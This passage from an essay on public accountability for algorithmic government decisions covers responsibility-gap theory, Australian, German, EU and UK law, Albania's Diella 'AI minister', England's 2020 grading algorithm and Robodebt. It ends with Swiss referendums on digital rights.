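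Bovens and Zouridis saw a constitutional problem in this, because designers were in effect finishing the legislature's work although nobody supervised them as lawmakers. They wanted agencies to publish the rules inside their systems and give recourse to people whom those rules treat harshly. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about newer systems. Residents complain to politicians about results, but designers set the priorities behind those results much earlier, so an official who reviews each result acts too late. Santoro wants governments to set limits in advance on what a system may aim for, which data it may use, when it must pass a case to a person, and when somebody must review the system or shut it down.

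Santoro also separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much efficiency to give up for fairness. The distinction helps decide who should do what. Parliament can sensibly debate whether adult children should have to support their parents, but not how to code an empty box on a form. But a designer may not notice when she has moved from an administrative question to a political one.

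Publication would help, but governments have been slow to publish. Mark and Morison (2025) write in *Governing AI Decision‐Making* that the Dutch public registry lists only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies there have reported. The French family benefits agency at first refused to release the code of its welfare-scoring system because this would "give fraudsters the keys".

Gualdi and Cordella (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making*, studied the British visa authority and the American risk score COMPAS. They argue that software and administrative rules become so entangled that the machine and the people share responsibility. This fairly describes how both contribute to the result, but it is less helpful for deciding who should answer for it, since the machine cannot answer for its share.

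Delegation can also be defective when every letter carries an official's name. Dozens of people may have contributed to a system without any of them controlling the whole. Officers may accept its results because their working conditions push them to, or because they do not know where it is weak. In each case the official has formally kept the power but has not exercised it. One remedy is to give the public enough information to judge the system directly. Another is to let auditors examine it on the public's behalf, which works better for technical or confidential material. Some official guidelines describe something like an audit, but do not make clear what auditors are entitled to see or what they should establish. An auditor who checked only whether the ministry followed its own procedure would not find out who decided about the adult son.

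### Objections to rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) argues that relying on algorithms too complex for people to follow threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the algorithms decide well. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in those decisions. He holds that a legitimate procedure must produce good results and also let the people it affects participate in it and understand it. Algorithms that people cannot follow reduce both participation and understanding.

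Danaher borrows from an old objection to government by experts. Even if some people do know best, those they would rule could reasonably reject their authority, because they cannot verify the claim to know best and have not agreed to defer to it. The same objection applies to a machine that has outperformed the officers. Danaher considers resisting such systems, which would mean giving up their benefits, and accommodating them, for instance by making them easier to understand or keeping people involved. He doubts that either will work well enough.

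Defenders of automation can reply that most citizens do not participate in interest-rate decisions or understand how regulators license medicines, and that few people call these decisions illegitimate. But a member of parliament can summon the central bank's governor and ask her to explain a decision. Danaher's premise seems too strong if it requires every citizen to understand every decision, but about right if it requires only that somebody who answers to the citizens understands it. A readable rule that the minister has adopted would meet this weaker requirement, unlike a model that nobody in the government can explain.

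Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asked whether a person should be able to insist on a human decision. He examined several possible grounds: that people decide more accurately, that those affected deserve to take part and hear reasons, and that machine decisions do wider harm to society. He found that none supports a general right. Officials often decide without a hearing or a proper explanation, and a government can build both into an automated process. Huq would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would take account of privacy, equality and fair procedure.

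Huq's argument is a good answer to people who assume that human decisions are careful, but it does not settle the question of authority, because he asks what the claimant may demand from the state. Parliament might still be entitled to know which official made the decision even if the family had no right to a human one.

Abiri treats legitimacy as a question of what leads people to recognise power as rightful. He recommends placing the rules for AI in institutions that a society already treats as authoritative, giving reasons in a form that people there find credible, and guaranteeing a real review of decisions. This is practical advice for a ministry, but people may mistakenly accept a system because nobody has told them how it works. If they withdraw their acceptance on finding out, their earlier acceptance was little evidence that the system is legitimate.

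### What the law allows

Australia's federal parliament has dealt with the problem by declaring whose decision it is. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which are then legally treated as the head's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for the immigration minister. A refused claimant therefore has a decision to appeal against and an office-holder to name in the appeal. Department heads also never see most of the decisions their officers make in their name, but an officer who refuses a claim has at least considered it. When a computer refuses a claim, the decision legally belongs to the department head, possibly without anybody having considered the case. The home care scheme reached a similar position with human delegates, because they had to accept the algorithm's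 result.

Where no such provision applies, a computer's output may not count as a decision. An officer of the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, that the office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, including interest. He paid it. The office then said that it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had gone through the mental process in this case. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to reflect changes in how departments make decisions.

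The majority's view has some logic, since public money should not be lost through a typing error. But it also means that a department could write to someone in its own name, take his payment and then disown the letter. The case concerned a letter sent by accident, so it does not show how the court would treat a department that deliberately automated a decision. It does explain why parliaments pass provisions like section 6A.

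These provisions are easiest to accept for decisions that amount to arithmetic, such as whether income exceeds a limit. They are harder to defend for decisions that require judgement, such as whether support is reasonable or need is serious. A statute can attribute such a judgement to an official even though the official never made it. A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme brought automated determinations of this kind into the legislative debate.

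Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves them neither discretion nor room for evaluation. This excludes most inferred rules, which are most appealing where the law is too vague to code by hand. The hardship statute merely "allows" a grant, so the ministry probably could not fully automate its decisions under section 35a. Germany's separate code for social benefits is more flexible. It lets an authority automate a decision if nothing about the individual case calls for an official to handle it, but the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. That duty would help the woman who had left her husband if she knew to mention him.

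Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and, most importantly for governments, decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, since a public body could always ask an official to take the final step. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a ministry whose officers nearly always follow the rule's recommendation might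 already be making automated decisions. It remains unsettled how heavily officials must rely on a recommendation for this to apply. The American admissions officers who barely responded to their scores would presumably not meet the threshold.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances if they tell people, let them comment and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". If courts read "meaningful" strictly, this should stop a ministry from avoiding the rules by having an official who only presses a button.

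In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's version as well, to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Mark and Morison see a common trend since 2024 in the United States, the European Union and China, where governments are loosening safeguards in favour of innovation. The British change fits that description, since it drops the presumption that a person should make the decision, although it keeps the claimant's right to reach a person afterwards.

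### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system named Diella would be minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes a plan for Diella to assess every bid independently and make public tenders "100% free of corruption". The plan seemed to delegate ministerial authority to a machine.

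DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that the president approved. Instead, the second article of the 12 September decree appointing Rama as prime minister made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and the decree on the cabinet three days later repeated this. Neither decree gave the system any power.

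Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the government counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal by September 2025. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a video message from the avatar in November 2026 gave totals of over 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. All these figures come from the government and measure the use of a service desk.

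The system has apparently made no procurement decisions. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency told journalists that the project was "still in development" and that her staff had only just finished the technical specifications. In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026) says that technology will support each stage but people will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand.

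Critics had objected from the start that no machine could hold the office. According to DW, they read Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every minister to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister helped with a fraud: "The programmer?" Rama had introduced Diella as a delegate, but he answered that the government does not delegate final decisions to it and uses it to process data quickly, as Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports.

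Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The court called Diella a platform without legal personality or the ability to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the constitution and the law give to an official. Responsibility for anything done through AI therefore stays with the official who holds the power. The court also wanted a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight and the ability to suspend them.

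The court did not rule on whether the arrangement was constitutional, though Rama's supporters could present the decision as a victory. It held that the decrees addressed one named person and laid down no general rules, so it could not review them in the abstract, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about powers. Two judges dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they thought the court should have decided the substance, because a minister must be a person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also rejected the claim that Diella's title was only a matter of image. The majority's reasoning arguably gives the opposition much of what it wanted, since Diella cannot be a minister without any powers.

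Prosecutors have been investigating an alleged scheme to rig tenders at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, and its director was charged and placed under house arrest. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. The case still illustrates how discretion moves to designers. If software chose the winning bids, someone who wanted to cheat could approach the people who maintain the code instead of bribing an official. Kayser-Bril warns in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that these people could favour a bidder by altering the program or its training data without leaving a trace. Rama has promised a process that people can check by hand, which would be a real safeguard against this if the finished system includes it.

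Parliament is poorly placed to make sure that it does. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) found that the prime minister's office and agencies such as AKSHI supervised the system, and that no parliamentary body was responsible for it. It called for a law specifying who is accountable for an AI system's actions. The Constitutional Court has since said in general terms that the official with the legal power is accountable. But El País reports that the government has never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Before the new procurement system awards its first contract, a bidder would need to know which official signs the award and whether that official may refuse to sign.

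## Who is responsible when a machine-made decision is wrong

Albania's Constitutional Court held that responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the official who holds the legal power. A parliament can force such an official out, and a court can order her department to pay compensation. But blaming her may be unfair if she could not have foreseen or prevented the mistake. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether machines can cause harm that nobody deserves blame for.

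### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that they can. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
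3. Nobody else has that control either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manual transfers control to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. No manual can do this for a lift that has changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors as it learns.

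Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, because he thinks people will not stop using them. Society would then have to blame people who lacked control or find a new way to deal with the harm.

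### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems:

- A **culpability gap** exists when harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A **moral accountability gap** exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis.
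- A **public accountability gap** exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
- An **active responsibility gap** exists when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the hardship ministry wrongly refused to help a family and then compensated them for losing their home, they might still never learn why they were refused. If the ministry published its whole rule, they could learn why, but perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the error.

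Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that learning is only one cause of these gaps. Even when software does not learn, a company may keep it secret from the agency that uses it, or data may pass through so many offices that a citizen with a wrong entry on her file cannot find out whom to ask.

### Many hands and the nearest person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He called it "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual solutions are to blame the person at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility.

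In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people who made the mistakes. He also argues that blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He would rather ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

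Not knowing about a failure does not always excuse an official. An executive may be unable to foresee that a particular drilling crew will skip a particular check, but some failures are so common that any competent official should expect them. By this standard, the head of a benefits ministry could not claim to be surprised that officers with two minutes per file approved nearly everything the rule recommended. But Thompson admits that even when investigators have identified every individual's fault, those faults may add up to much less than the harm.

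*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which too much blame falls on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early news coverage blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had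 given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Green gave a similar warning about human oversight, and the danger grows when many people are involved in a decision. When it is hard to trace who designed a rule, who approved it and who skipped a test, the officer whose name appears under the refusal is the easiest person to identify.

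### Arguments that there is no gap

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to include new technological entities. Others read him as proposing a forward-looking kind of responsibility, in which people respond to a failure by correcting what caused it. A ministry should correct a faulty rule, but the family that lost its home may also want to know who let the fault through, and they cannot learn that from the correction.

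Another reply is that whoever chooses to use an unpredictable system must answer for that choice. The owner of a tiger cannot predict when it will bite, but the law in many countries makes him pay for the injury because he chose to keep a tiger. On this view, the first premise of Matthias's argument is wrong, because a person can be responsible for a particular outcome she did not control if she knowingly exposed others to the risk. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. A benefits ministry usually has an alternative, because its officers can go on deciding claims.

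Suppose a minister adopts a rule after thorough tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than her officers. If it then wrongly denies a family benefits, she must explain her decision and make sure the family is compensated, but she may not deserve blame, because she chose well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar argument by Simpson and Müller (2016) that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, as engineers have for bridges. That is true in general, but a ministry that skipped obvious tests on a benefits rule could hardly use that uncertainty as an excuse.

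Choosing a system therefore always makes someone answerable for it, though not necessarily to blame when it is wrong. This seems acceptable, since human officials also make honest mistakes that call for an apology and compensation but not punishment.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

A decision procedure can leave nobody responsible even when no machine is involved. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. They count someone as responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Suppose the board decides first and refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. By this definition, neither is responsible, because the governor could have refused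 even if the board had agreed, and the governor could not overrule the board's refusal.

In a related paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov add "second-order responsibility", which is responsibility for a gap in which nobody is accountable. If the board had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner and would have been responsible for his death if she refused. The board could therefore have prevented the gap, so it is responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some level.

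The definition is very strict. Most people would blame the board directly, because its refusal was enough to ensure the execution. The theorem also does not apply directly to a ministry, where officials act many times and often do not know what others have done. But second-order responsibility is still useful for governments. A minister who adopts a rule without giving anyone the power to correct it is to blame if a wrong refusal cannot be put right, even though she may not be to blame for the refusal itself.

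### Does a fixed rule open a gap?

Matthias's argument is about machines that keep learning while in use. An inferred rule usually stops changing once analysts have fitted it, and a ministry can use the same version for years. Whether his argument still applies depends on how much anyone can find out about the rule.

Matthias describes several degrees of control. People can read and correct explicit rules. They cannot read a trained neural network, but they can still test it. If the network keeps learning, testing becomes unreliable because the network may change after the test.

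A readable inferred rule therefore does not create the kind of gap Matthias describes. A fixed but unreadable rule is a harder case, because the ministry can measure how often it goes wrong but cannot predict which families it will wrongly refuse. Matthias thinks such error rates do not settle who is responsible, because they do not rule out a particular error.

A ministry seems responsible for wrong decisions even if it doesn't know which families its rule will wrong. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child he might hit, but that doesn't excuse him. If a ministry knows that its rule wrongly refuses one family in a hundred, and uses it for 100,000 families, it knows that it will wrong about 1,000 of them. It may have a good justification, for instance that human officers would wrong 2,000, but it cannot claim ignorance. A ministry that never measured the error rate could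 have done so, and is therefore at fault for not knowing it.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. It sets out four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals, including that nobody should be held responsible for more than they could foresee and that the shares should add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that, within their model, no method can meet all four conditions once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and people and agents influence each other in a loop. Below that level of autonomy, at least one method can meet them all. Their measure of autonomy depends partly on how often a system acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, so a fixed rule that nearly always decides as officers would should score low. But the theorem shows only that a fair division of responsibility exists, and a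 government may still not have made one.

A system that keeps learning is different because the version used to refuse a family may not be the version that passed the tests. But somebody still decided to let it keep learning. A ministry could instead collect new data, fit a new version and test it before putting it into use. If the ministry skips these steps to save money, it is choosing to accept the resulting unpredictability.

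Fixed rules can still create the other gaps. An agency may refuse to explain a rule, and its engineers may not think about the people the rule affects. Two failures caused by fixed rules in England and Australia show how this happens.

### England's school grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, which most universities use to select students. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to make sure that, as far as possible, grades followed a similar pattern to previous years. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject.

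For larger classes, Ofqual's model used the ranking but ignored the predicted grades. It first calculated what share of a school's students in a subject should get each grade. If every student's earlier exam results were known, the formula was

$$\text{share in 2020} = C + (q - p)$$

Here $C$ is the share of the school's recent students who got the grade. National data and students' earlier exam results are used to predict that share for the 2020 students ($q$) and for the school's recent students ($p$). The difference between $q$ and $p$ raises the school's past results if the 2020 students are stronger than the recent ones, and lowers them if they are weaker.

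Suppose 10% of a school's recent chemistry students got an A. Based on national data, the predicted share of A grades is 20% for the 2020 students and 15% for the earlier ones. The school's share of A grades for 2020 is then 10 + 20 − 15, or 15%. In a class of 20, the three students at the top of the teachers' ranking get an A, and the fourth gets a lower grade however good her work is.

The model used teachers' predicted grades for classes of five or fewer and gave those grades some weight in slightly larger classes. This made statistical sense because a few past results are a poor guide. But private schools have more small classes, and teachers' predictions were generally higher than the model's grades, so private school students gained more from the exception.

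On 13 August, students learned that 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than their teachers had predicted (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three). Many of the predictions were generous, so this figure is not an error rate. When the government withdrew the model four days later and let students keep the teachers' grade if it was higher, the share of grades at A or above rose to about 38%, compared with about 25% the year before. The more serious fault was that a model could predict a school's overall results correctly and still give a particular student the wrong grade, and an outstanding student at a school with poor past results could do little about it.

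On 26 August, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had resigned the day before. The government also announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, would leave because Johnson wanted new official leadership there. Williamson kept his post until a reshuffle in September 2021.

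The formula was fixed and did roughly what Williamson's direction had asked for, so "mutant" is misleading: it suggests that the algorithm had changed in a way nobody could predict, as in Matthias's argument. Ministers also had warnings. In July, the House of Commons Education Committee raised concerns about fairness to disadvantaged students and asked Ofqual to publish the model. On 11 August, two days before England released its results, Scotland abandoned a similar approach after protests.

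There was no culpability gap, because identifiable people had the knowledge and the power to act. Williamson chose to keep grades in line with earlier years and could have changed that aim. Ofqual designed the formula, and its officials could have insisted more strongly that, without exams, no formula would treat individual students fairly. Both deserve some blame, but only officials lost their jobs at the time.

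### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an even simpler rule to claim back welfare payments. The rule was not learned from officials' past decisions, so its failure is not evidence about learned rules. *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* (Sheehy and Ng, 2024) calls the scheme an AI system, but its definition includes software that follows simple pre-programmed rules. The case is relevant here because a public inquiry examined in unusual detail who was responsible.

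Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the number of fortnights and compared the average with their fortnightly reports. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, at 2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight for which she had reported none. The department then demanded repayment unless people could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

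The scheme began in 2015, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. According to Sheehy and Ng, the scheme produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 450,000 people. Some lost their homes or became seriously ill, and some killed themselves. Many had assumed a person had checked the calculation.

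The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that income averaging was probably inconsistent with the law, so officials could have seen the problem without predicting how a machine would behave.

Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet without the warning that it required a change in the law. The commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled and had failed to make sure the scheme was lawful. Morrison rejected these findings. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

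The commission also criticised officials. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known the cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted to pursue it. When she later received information indicating that the scheme was illegal, she did nothing of substance.

The consequences came slowly and fell mostly on public funds. Under a settlement that a court approved in 2021, the government repaid or cancelled unlawful debts and paid 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million. Campbell resigned from a later government post soon after the Royal Commission's report. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had together breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption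 Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after a review of how its commissioner handled a conflict of interest.

Thompson criticises the American commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001 for refusing to blame individuals and citing general causes such as a "failure of imagination". He argues that reformers cannot redesign an office without knowing what the person in it did wrong. The Robodebt commission did establish what individuals did wrong. Its findings show that responsibility is hard to trace when many people are involved, but that an inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses can trace much of it.

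### Do people blame politicians less when a machine decides?

In *Automated (Un)accountability*, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Izdebski (2022) argues that computer systems give officials an excuse to avoid responsibility. Whether the excuse works depends on how the public reacts, and experiments provide some indirect evidence.

In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*) let people delegate a task that affected somebody else. They found that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If voters react the same way, a minister would have a reason to prefer an algorithm to an official even if both made equally good decisions.

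Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's worry about operators and suggests that an officer who fails to catch a rule's mistake could get much of the blame.

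The two results suggest that people who delegate to a machine may escape some blame while those who work beside it do not. But neither experiment was about politicians. A minister has opponents and journalists who want to show that the decision was hers, and voters already expect her to answer for her department. In 2020, students protesting outside the education department chanted insults at the algorithm but also demanded Williamson's resignation. Although Johnson tried blaming the algorithm, it is uncertain whether this works as a political defence.

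### A division of duties

A government can reduce these problems by deciding, before it uses a rule, who will be responsible for what. A fair division of responsibility would match each person's duties to what they can find out and change.

| Who | What they can find out | What they can change | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The purpose of the decision and whom it affects | The law and the reports it requires | Whether a machine may make this kind of decision, and under what safeguards |
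| Minister | The aim of the rule, its test results and any warnings | The aim, and whether to adopt or suspend the rule | The choice to use it, and how it weighs one kind of mistake against another |
| Agency | How the rule performs, and what complaints and appeals reveal | The rule, its testing and officers' working conditions | Legality, accuracy, explanations and honest reports to the minister |
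| Supplier | How it built the system and where the system is weak | The code and its documentation | Defects that it hid or should have found |
| Caseworker | The facts of the case in front of her | The decision, if she has the power and time to change it | Her own judgement, and reporting faults she notices |

Ignorance should excuse people only if they could not reasonably have found out. The minister remains politically responsible to parliament, even for faults that were not hers. A caseworker should not be held responsible for a refusal she had no power to change, which would protect her from taking the blame for the system's faults. For example, the assessors in Australia's home care scheme could be held responsible for the information they recorded but not for the funding level.

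Under this division, there may still be faults that neither office is responsible for, such as when a change in the housing market makes an accurate rule inaccurate. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance who must monitor how an organisation is designed and correct or report its defects. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people caused the failure itself. A benefits ministry could require one named official to test the rule every few months and give that official the power to suspend it.

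As a further safeguard, Sheehy and Ng propose that software could approve a claim by itself, but a person would have to review every refusal, and the claimant would automatically get an advocate. This would help people who don't know they can complain. But reviewers would need to check the rule's legality as well as its arithmetic, since an official who trusted the averaging formula would have confirmed many of the Robodebt debts.

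Under this division, Williamson would have been the first to answer for the English grades, because he set the aim, had been warned and could have stopped the release. Ofqual would have answered for the formula and the advantage it gave to small classes. Teachers would have answered for ranking students honestly, but not for the grades the model produced. Collier and Slater left their posts while Williamson kept his, which did not match what each could have known and changed. The case is a weak test of the supplier's duties, because the regulator designed the model itself.

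Robodebt is a harder test of this division of responsibility, although the blame under it is clear enough. The agency ran an unlawful scheme and concealed the problem, and Morrison failed to ask why the warning about the law had disappeared. Some caseworkers met the responsibilities listed for them in the table. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts, but they did not act on her warnings.

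Assigning these duties in advance might still not have prevented the harm, because each office depended on the one below it for honest information. Tribunal members had ruled against debts based on averaging, but the department did not appeal, and the rulings stayed unpublished. The Royal Commission also found that departments had misled the Ombudsman. An overseer who reported only to the head of the department might have met the same silence as Taylor. The overseer would need the right to see legal advice and tribunal rulings, and a duty to report findings directly to parliament.

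## Whether a referendum on machine-made decisions would be wise

A parliament can set out the duties of ministers, agencies and overseers in an ordinary statute. If machine-made decisions are controversial, a government might also want to hold a referendum. It could ask voters whether machines may make a whole class of decisions, such as all decisions on benefits, or whether to adopt one named system. In places that allow it, opponents could ask voters to strike down a law that adopts a system. By the end of 2026 no country appeared to have held a national referendum on letting machines decide cases, but Switzerland and California had held votes on closely related questions.

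### Two Swiss votes

On 30 November 2025 the canton of Zurich voted on a right "not to be judged by a machine". The Pirate Party had collected signatures for it as part of a wider right to "digital integrity", according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. The cantonal government's report on the initiative, *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2024), lists five other rights in the package, including rights to be forgotten and to live offline. The package would have bound only cantonal and municipal authorities. The government argued that existing law already covered most of it and that the initiative would raise false expectations. About 25% of voters supported the initiative, according to Immo Invest's *Zurich readjusts housing and transport policy*.

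Zurich's vote on the digital integrity initiative does not establish that most people there don't mind being judged by machines. More than 90% of voters in Geneva and Neuchâtel had approved versions without a right against such judgement, but Zurich's version also added a right not to be tracked, measured or analysed. Nearly all parties had backed the versions in Geneva and Neuchâtel, while Zurich's parliament opposed the initiative. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) explains that parliament put a counter-proposal on the same ballot that took up part of the demands. The initiative was also only a general request, which parliament would have had to turn into a constitutional text. Nobody could tell voters whether a speed-camera fine or a computer-marked exam would count as being judged by a machine.

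Switzerland has also voted on a specific government system, a state electronic identity, which only proves who people are and makes no decisions about them. Voters had heavily defeated a similar proposal in 2021, according to Internet Society's *The referendum is not a rejection of digitalization*. SwissFederalism reports that the new version offered stronger guarantees of security, transparency and data protection. It passed in September 2025 with 50.39% of the vote on a turnout of 49.55%, according to the Swiss federal government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025), so only about a quarter of the electorate voted for it. Still, the first defeat gave lawmakers a strong reason to improve the system before anyone built it, which may be the best practical argument for letting the public vote.

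### The case for asking the voters

The argument from principle for a referendum draws on John Locke's 17th-century claim that a legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because it holds that power only by delegation from the people. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a modern version in German constitutional law. A statute must authorise any interference with freedom or property, and the officials who use public power must owe their posts to a government that parliament put in office. If a machine decides without an official, a suitable statute can meet the first requirement but not the second. German law allows exceptions for good reasons, such as a private body's superior expertise. Supporters of a referendum can argue that an exception for machine-made decisions would be large enough to change who governs, so it should require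 the people's consent.

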